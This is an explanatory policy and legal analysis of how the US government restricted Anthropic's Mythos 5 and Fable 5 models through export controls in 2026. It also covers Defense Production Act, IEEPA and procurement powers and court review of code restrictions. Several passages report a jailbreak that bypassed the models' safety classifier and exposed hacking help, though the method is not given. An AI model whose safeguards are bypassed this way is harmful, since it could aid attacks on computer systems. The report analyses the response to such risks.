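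The letter combined the breadth of the first provision with the speed of the second. The legal difficulty is that neither provision alone clearly allows both. The letter applied a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services to Canadian programmers and French hospitals, and the department had not publicly gone through the procedure for naming an emerging technology.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but considers a worldwide license requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Just Security similarly says that letters of this kind are a familiar way to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but that none had covered every foreigner in the world before.

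The government's best defense probably rests on the word "diversion". If Anthropic cannot tell who its users are, a Chinese intelligence officer could get around a rule limited to customers in China by opening an account in Paris. But this argument applies to almost any online service. If it were enough, BIS could extend any control on a few countries to the whole world, and the regulation's list of countries would mean very little.

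Mayer Brown also points out that the department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Information counts as technology only in relation to some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. Whether hosted access counts as an export was also unsettled.

Legal opinion was divided. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "facially plausible", though he wrote before the letter was public and had to guess at its basis. He also thought a ban on all foreign access would depend on the government showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The published text supports Bullock's view more, because Lutnick did not offer the kind of explanation Rozenshtein had expected the government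 to need.

### The government's account

Officials say they acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a highly credible partner of both sides had found the bypass, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

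White House officials had the NSA check Amazon's findings and felt that they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him that he was making a "bad decision". A senior official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

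The officials' underlying complaint was that Anthropic, after months of warning that Mythos could help hackers, seemed unconcerned when someone showed that the safeguards on the public version could fail. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Some of the claims against Anthropic have much weaker support. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but the outlet could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic says the White House never raised it with the company. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied that there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within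 15 minutes.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic says nobody told it what to fix, so it never refused to fix anything. By its account, the government had given it only verbal evidence by the evening of June 12. The company then reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and concluded that the bypass was narrow and had revealed a few minor, known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.

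Outside experts mostly objected to the order. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, and the signers had presumably not seen whatever the NSA knew, so these opinions are less reliable on any secret evidence than on the published facts.

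The two accounts overlap more than the public quarrel suggested. Both sides accept that a bypass existed, that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down before Lutnick sent the letter, and that Anthropic left it running. They disagree about what a narrow bypass implies. Anthropic judged the bypass by the capabilities it had exposed, which other models already had. Officials seem to have focused on what another bypass might expose, since they told Axios that only Mythos was capable enough to be a national security threat.

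Anthropic's statements give the officials some support here. The company had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that it relied on monitoring to catch attackers when that happened. It had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. But a government that finds this arrangement unacceptable would object to releasing any model of this kind to the public. The Amazon report added little to that objection, which the government could have raised during the testing before June 9.

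### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in person at the Commerce Department on June 15. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day, with officials reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts doubt that any current model can have such safeguards. By June 18 the two sides were discussing a more achievable goal, a shared way of judging when a bypass is serious.

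The department then restored access in two steps.

| Letter | Who needed a license | Power the department kept |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic, to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere | To keep the rule until further notice |
| June 26 | The same, except that Mythos 5 could go to listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees | To adjust the requirement if circumstances changed |
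| June 30 | Nobody | To impose a new requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments |

The partial exemption let a short list of known organizations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use Fable. This makes sense if the concern is who uses the model. Anthropic described the recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier in June, according to Fortune (2026). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observed that the letter's explicit exemption for foreign employees resolved the deemed-export problem for the exempted organizations. The letter did not explain why using a hosted model would be a deemed export.

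On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new BIS evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

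Anthropic's announcement said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised to let the government evaluate its frontier models before release, to share information about bypasses quickly and to set aside computing power for joint research. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is.

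Some of these measures were clearly useful. A common severity scale, for example, might have prevented much of the argument on June 12. But Anthropic agreed to them while its two best models were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The executive order had made early government access optional for developers, but Anthropic could now be penalized for breaking its promise to provide it. Lutnick did not define what would count as a breach, or offer the company a hearing or an appeal if he thought it had committed one. Spencer Fane's description of the outcome as a "conditional reprieve" seems fair, though the firm is not neutral, since its lawyers represented a company that sued over the order.

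### Questions from Congress

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the facts behind the finding about military intelligence and the technical tests that supported it. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

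The members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires before officials identify an emerging technology. If it had not, they asked what allowed it to skip that process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. That describes how BIS ordinarily uses such letters, and it may well be enough for the military-intelligence rule, but it does not address the ECRA provision, the one the members had asked about.

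Kessler also denied that Jassy's warning had caused the order. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that BIS does not make such assessments itself and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the center evaluated the bypass before the letter went out, it had about a day to do so.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Some Republicans were also uneasy. Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". This is hard to reconcile with his defense, at the same hearing, of one of the most drastic export restrictions in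 years, unless he objects only to rules that also bind the government.

### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases, and had built it on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, so even a perfectly targeted version of the order would have cut off their access to the models.

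Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to set aside the order and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). In its complaint, Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA and other statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban*, 2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a small company may never regain ground it loses to competitors during a suspension.

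The models became available again a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying that the case "was never just about Legion". Legion might have argued that Lutnick's threat to reimpose the controls meant the dispute was not over, but a small company with its software working again has little reason to pay to litigate the point. In 1978, the secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai also ended before any judge had to rule on them.

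### What the shutdown cost and achieved

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what the 18 days cost. Anthropic referred to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but Fable had been available for only three days, and many of those people had probably never used it. The company's other models kept working, so most customers could use a weaker one instead.

The harm was greatest where people specifically needed the newest model. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using or testing Fable. Gizmodo reported that Trump turned down the British prime minister's request for an exemption. In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the shutdown a "wake-up call" about depending on foreign technology. Such statements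 are easy to make, and European governments had worried about American technology companies well before June, but the order gave them a much better example of the risk than they had had before.

Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights alone could have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from accessing the model they needed to repair. The exemption for foreign employees came two weeks after the order and at first covered only Mythos.

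The order's clearest benefit was a better classifier. Its security benefit is harder to establish. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could reproduce Amazon's results. Those models stayed online, so an attacker could still get that level of help on June 13. The order did more to protect against abilities that only Mythos had, if another bypass would have released them, but no public evidence shows that anyone was close to finding one. Defenders also lost access to the models covered by the order. The open letter called this dangerous at a time when, by its estimate, Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

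The order may also have discouraged the kind of testing that led to it. Amazon's researchers found and reported a weakness in a partner's product, as security researchers are supposed to do, and the product then went off the market. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. Companies that test one another's models have a similar reason not to report flaws, at least until they know that a report will lead to a repair rather than a shutdown.

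R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That argument is good for software people can download but weak here, because the servers running the models were a chokepoint and the order took effect within five hours.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

The government delayed the next model's public release without a letter. On June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. The company had shown officials the model beforehand and said it was limiting the launch "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

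Accounts differ slightly on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the partners as government-approved. The wider release still had to wait for officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

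The delay of about twelve days was well under the 30 days in the executive order, but the order provides for government access before trusted partners receive a model. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6 while the public waited, and the order does not describe a wait between release to partners and release to the public. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

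The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Keeping the cyber tests secret is reasonable, since a published test could show attackers which abilities to look for. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. A developer planning a release would want to know who decides, how long the decision can take and whether anyone can review it, and publishing those details would not help attackers.

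### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the letter, the staged release of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a de facto licensing system, though no single step created one. During the June order's first weekend, a person familiar with it made a similar point to Axios: "Companies will not screw with the White House." The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), asked how voluntary the review could be after what had happened to Anthropic.

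Officials have done little to discourage this reading. One told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, raised the threat of export controls again in October.

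OpenAI was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 because no letter applied to it, so in that sense the system is not licensing. In practice, it resembles the way encryption companies in the early 1990s reached agreement with the NSA on their products before applying for a license. Unlike AI developers, those companies had an application to file and a published list of the products that needed a license.

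Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who approves one party's access to a new model before an election and not the other's, or who holds back a company's model while a favored competitor releases its own. The June order already shows the problem, because many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, and the government could not easily disprove this without publishing its reasons. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security.

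Many of the critics still want the government to have the power to block a model. Anthropic wrote on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay days earlier, with outside testing and protection against political favoritism. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule the president.

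Others would prefer that the government had no such power. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals would ignore restrictions while the United States fell behind, and that the government should focus on making computer systems harder to attack. Better defenses would help no matter which country a dangerous model came from. But they take time to install, and a short, well-founded delay could provide some of that time.

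### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Each would also leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model, which would create a full licensing system, the opposite of what the June 2 order promised.

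The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast the models' capabilities grow.

Any of the three would settle the question that Lutnick's letter left open, because the government's power would no longer depend on calling a customer's use of a model an export. That power would also be broader, since export law requires a foreigner to be involved in the transaction, while a regulator that can block a dangerous model can keep it from Americans too.

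None of this would help soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Developers will release several generations of models before then, and the government has the voluntary framework and the threat of another letter to deal with them.

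## Emergency, production and procurement powers

Officials who want to restrict a model without relying on export law could try to use the Defense Production Act, the president's emergency economic powers or the government's own purchases. None clearly lets the government forbid an American company to release a model to Americans. But officials have used or threatened to use each of them on AI, and the government's buying power can make it very expensive for a company to refuse a request.

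### What the Defense Production Act can order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get supplies ahead of civilian customers. It has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times. LawAI notes that official guidance now covers terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and other disasters. The president can use the Act without declaring an emergency.

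The Act's priorities power lets an official attach a rating to a contract, and the company must fill that contract before its unrated ones. If a cloud company has promised 10,000 chips to a startup and the Pentagon places a rated order for the same chips, the startup has to wait. A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used rated orders to set schedules for making masks and ventilators.

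The allocations power, which lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities, is closer to a power to stop an activity. Commerce Department rules allow directives ordering a company to stop or reduce production of an item. LawAI describes two ways to apply this power to AI. Officials could give scarce chips only to developers that meet licensing requirements, or order other developers to put different work ahead of potentially dangerous models. LawAI calls this approach unprecedentedly aggressive and considers it unlikely.

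In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocations power to stop exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval, so the Act has served as an export restriction at least once. LawAI overlooked this when it wrote that the government had not used the power since the Cold War.

That precedent does not carry over well to AI models. The agency acted because American hospitals were short of masks, but releasing a model does not use it up. The Act also forbids officials to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the president finds that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without serious disruption. Chips might meet this test, in which case the government could take the chips a developer needs to train a model or to serve it to many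 people over the internet. But a developer needs very little computing power to post the weights of a model that is already trained.

The Act also lets the government pay companies to expand production. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million of this funding for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). An agency could make funding for an AI developer conditional on delaying a release, but the developer could decline the money.

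Voluntary agreements may be more useful. The president can approve agreements between competing companies if the agreements serve the national defense, and companies that follow them get a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that AI laboratories could use such an agreement to share safety research, or to pause or pace increases in the size of their training runs. The antitrust defense would remove one legal obstacle to a coordinated delay, but a laboratory that did not sign could still go ahead.

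Most of these powers are temporary. Congress's 2019 renewal of the Defense Production Act ran until September 2025. Congress has evidently extended the Act since then, because *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported a new invocation on October 23, 2026. Any AI policy based on the Act could still lapse if Congress failed to renew the Act again.

### The 2023 reporting rule

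The government used the Act on AI mainly to collect information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. Companies had to describe their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more computing power than the threshold later used in the AI Diffusion Rule, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

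The order did not cite the section of the Act it relied on. LawAI identifies it as section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The department said that by late January 2024 it had begun to require reports, but it did not publish the details. That September it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

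The government cannot use Section 705 to stop a release. A company that had reported its test results did not need approval to publish the model. Reporting can still make other powers more useful, because officials have more time to act if they learn about a dangerous model during training rather than on launch day.

Critics argued that the Act concerns production, not restriction. LawAI considered this objection legally dubious, and a duty to report is hard to describe as a restriction on release. The better objection was that Biden's order was unusual because it required reports indefinitely. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of defense-related industries, including one of the AI sector in 1994. When the Act was renewed in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that peacetime surveys intruded on American businesses.

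### The threat to compel Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act on Anthropic for almost the opposite purpose. It wanted the company's Claude models to be available for any lawful use. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's August ruling for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department.

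Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without the two restrictions. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same software under a different contract, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the restrictions on military systems.

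The episode shows why a power to compel production is a poor basis for forbidding a release. A rated order specifies what a company must deliver and to whom. After making that delivery, the company is free to serve everyone else. To keep a model off the market, officials would have to claim that they need the developer's staff or chips for something else, and a judge might well question whether that need was real.

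### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is much better suited to prohibition. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The president can then block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. Most American economic sanctions rest on this law. Presidents also used it to keep the export regulations in force when the ordinary export statute lapsed, so the encryption controls of the late 1990s partly depended on it.

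The government has already applied IEEPA to AI, though not to the release of a model. Since January 2025, Treasury rules issued under it have barred some American investment in Chinese companies that develop powerful AI systems. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those that train models capable of aiding cyberattacks.

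IEEPA has a clear advantage over export law for restricting hosted access, because it covers transactions, including services. The government would not have to show that a foreigner's use of a model is an export. A president who declared a suitable emergency could probably forbid Anthropic to sell access to customers in a particular country. A ban on sales to Americans would be much harder to justify, because such sales ordinarily involve no foreign interest. Officials might point to a developer's foreign shareholders, but that theory would let the president regulate most large American companies.

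### The Berman Amendment

Congress limited IEEPA in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which it broadened in 1994. The president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned app that carries its users' films and messages.

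Published model weights have a fair claim to the exemption. They are a finished file that anyone can copy, and the amendment covers information in any medium. The government could answer that people use weights to run a machine and do not read them. It could also cite an exception for some material that export law controls on national security grounds, but that exception is less useful now that the control list has no entry for model weights.

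Hosted access has a weaker claim to exemption. The Treasury's sanctions rules exempt material only if it is "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A federal appeals court accepted this interpretation in 2011 when it upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iran. But a model writes its answer only after the customer sends a prompt. A developer could reply that an answer in plain English is much closer to a publication than that software was, but the customer is still paying for new work made to order, which the Treasury's rule is meant to exclude.

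If courts accepted these distinctions, the president could use IEEPA to restrict hosted access more easily than open-weight release, even though a company can already withdraw hosted access itself.

### What the tariff ruling implies

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The administration had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports, but the Court held that this does not include a power to tax them. The ruling makes it risky to use the law's general language for purposes that Congress did not mention, especially when the economic stakes are high.

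The ruling is less of an obstacle to a ban on foreign access to a model. IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions, so the government would not need to rely on a broad reading of "regulate". The ruling would matter more if officials used IEEPA to build a general licensing system for AI, with testing standards and conditions on domestic releases. A developer could then argue that Congress had authorized sanctions, not the creation of an AI regulator.

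### Rules designed for imports

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, uses IEEPA to protect American communications networks and computer systems. It lets the Commerce Department block transactions that pose an undue or unacceptable risk and involve technology or services from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The department's list of adversaries includes China and Russia. In 2024 the department used these rules to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software in the United States, and in January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in cars.

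Under these rules, the department could forbid American companies to buy hosted access to a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 or to build it into their products. It could not use the rules to stop Anthropic from releasing Claude, because Anthropic is an American company and the rules address dangers from foreign suppliers.

Even against Chinese models, the rules would work better on businesses such as banks, which would probably obey a ban, than on individuals with their own copies of the weights. A developer or user could also cite the Berman Amendment to challenge a ban on downloading published weights.

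### The supply-chain designation

A government department can normally choose its suppliers. Anthropic did not dispute this and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. The legal dispute began because the government did much more than end a contract.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off access within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear safeguards, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

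The Pentagon then made formal designations under two statutes that let it exclude suppliers from sensitive computer systems. The statutes are worded differently, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
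| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation lawful, September 25 |

In the California case, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

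The evidence for a security threat was thin. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum written after Hegseth announced the designation. Officials first warned that Anthropic might shut down or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company had no access to models once the Pentagon installed them. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, although the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

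The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a 2–1 decision written by Judge Gregory Katsas. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a system without any hostile motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but its account of the disagreement is clear and quotes both sides.

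The difference in wording explains part of the conflict, since "any person" and "manipulate" are broader than "an adversary" and "subvert". But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording does not explain. The appeals court found no constitutional violation, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's speech. Lin had considered and rejected that explanation, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years.

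The Pentagon's practical argument is stronger than its evidence of sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of essential technology reserves control over its lawful uses. This uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a security threat or make other companies avoid it.

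Neither case has settled the matter. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling rejects the wider bans and the designation under the 2010 law. The government's appeal against her earlier temporary order is on hold.

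### How buying power can influence a release

The Pentagon's main agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company said the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that potential loss was business with other customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

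The government could use the same pressure to delay a release. Suppose the Pentagon required every AI supplier to submit new models for testing 90 days before launch and to keep their weights private. A developer could lawfully refuse, but it might lose both the Pentagon and defense contractors as customers. Many developers would accept the delay, so the government would never have to order them not to release a model. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

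This pressure has limits, because a company can decide that a release is worth more than its government business. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so it was still in force when Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public in June. The government needed the threat of criminal penalties under export law to get the model switched off.

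## How courts review restrictions on code, models and technical information

A developer that receives an order like the Commerce Department's June letter can challenge it mainly by arguing that it restricts speech protected by the First Amendment or that the agency had no power to issue it. Since the 1990s judges have heard such arguments in cases about encryption programs, gun designs and technical data. They have seldom reached a final decision, often because the government changed its rules or withdrew its order first.

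### Stopping speech in advance

The modern rule against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and officials had used it against a Minneapolis weekly that accused them of tolerating gangsters. The Supreme Court held that the state could punish a libel after publication but could not make the publisher satisfy a judge beforehand. It suggested a few exceptions, such as letting the government stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

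In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Court ruled for the newspapers because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. Mark and Scher describe the test as whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. That phrase comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only one other justice joined, so it is influential but not strictly the Court's rule. The 1979 injunction against *The Progressive* is a rare case in which a judge found that the government had met the burden.

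Licensing systems have a better chance of surviving. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films, but only if the censor went to court and proved that the law did not protect the film. The censor could hold the film back only briefly before the court ruled, and the court had to decide promptly. Other cases require clear standards for refusing a license. In a 1990 case about licenses for adult businesses, three justices would have dropped the requirement that the government go to court first, so it is uncertain how much of *Freedman* applies to an ordinary business license.

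### Rules about what code does

The government's burden also depends on its reason for the restriction. If it objects to a message, it must usually pass strict scrutiny by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule whose purpose is unrelated to any message faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the interest be important and that the rule not restrict much more speech than necessary. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government needed people to keep their cards whatever they thought of the war.

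This scheme is hard to apply to software because the same code can explain an idea to a programmer and make a computer do something. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) reviews how earlier courts handled the problem. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit presumed that programmers communicate with each other through code, but it upheld the ban on posting the program under intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs.

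The lighter test can also remove *Freedman*'s procedural requirements. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago did not have to meet them for its park permits, because the city issued permits without regard to what people planned to say. The Court still expected adequate standards and a way to get a refusal reviewed. Whether an AI license must meet *Freedman*'s requirements therefore depends largely on whether a judge sees it as more like a film censor's approval or a park permit.

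### Three suits over cryptography

Most challenges to the encryption controls were First Amendment cases because exporters had few other arguments. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that courts almost never reviewed export decisions unless someone claimed a violation of constitutional rights.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and needed no license. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, which the department classified as a munition. Karn argued that the distinction was irrational, because anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the programs, and that the restriction violated his freedom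 of speech.

Judge Charles Richey in Washington ruled for the government in 1996. The Arms Export Control Act barred him from reviewing the decision to put the disk on the Munitions List. On the constitutional question, he assumed that the source code was speech but held that the government was restricting the disk because of what it could do in a computer. The restriction therefore had to pass only the *O'Brien* test, and he found that it did. While Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules. No appeals court decided whether the government could treat the book and the disk differently.

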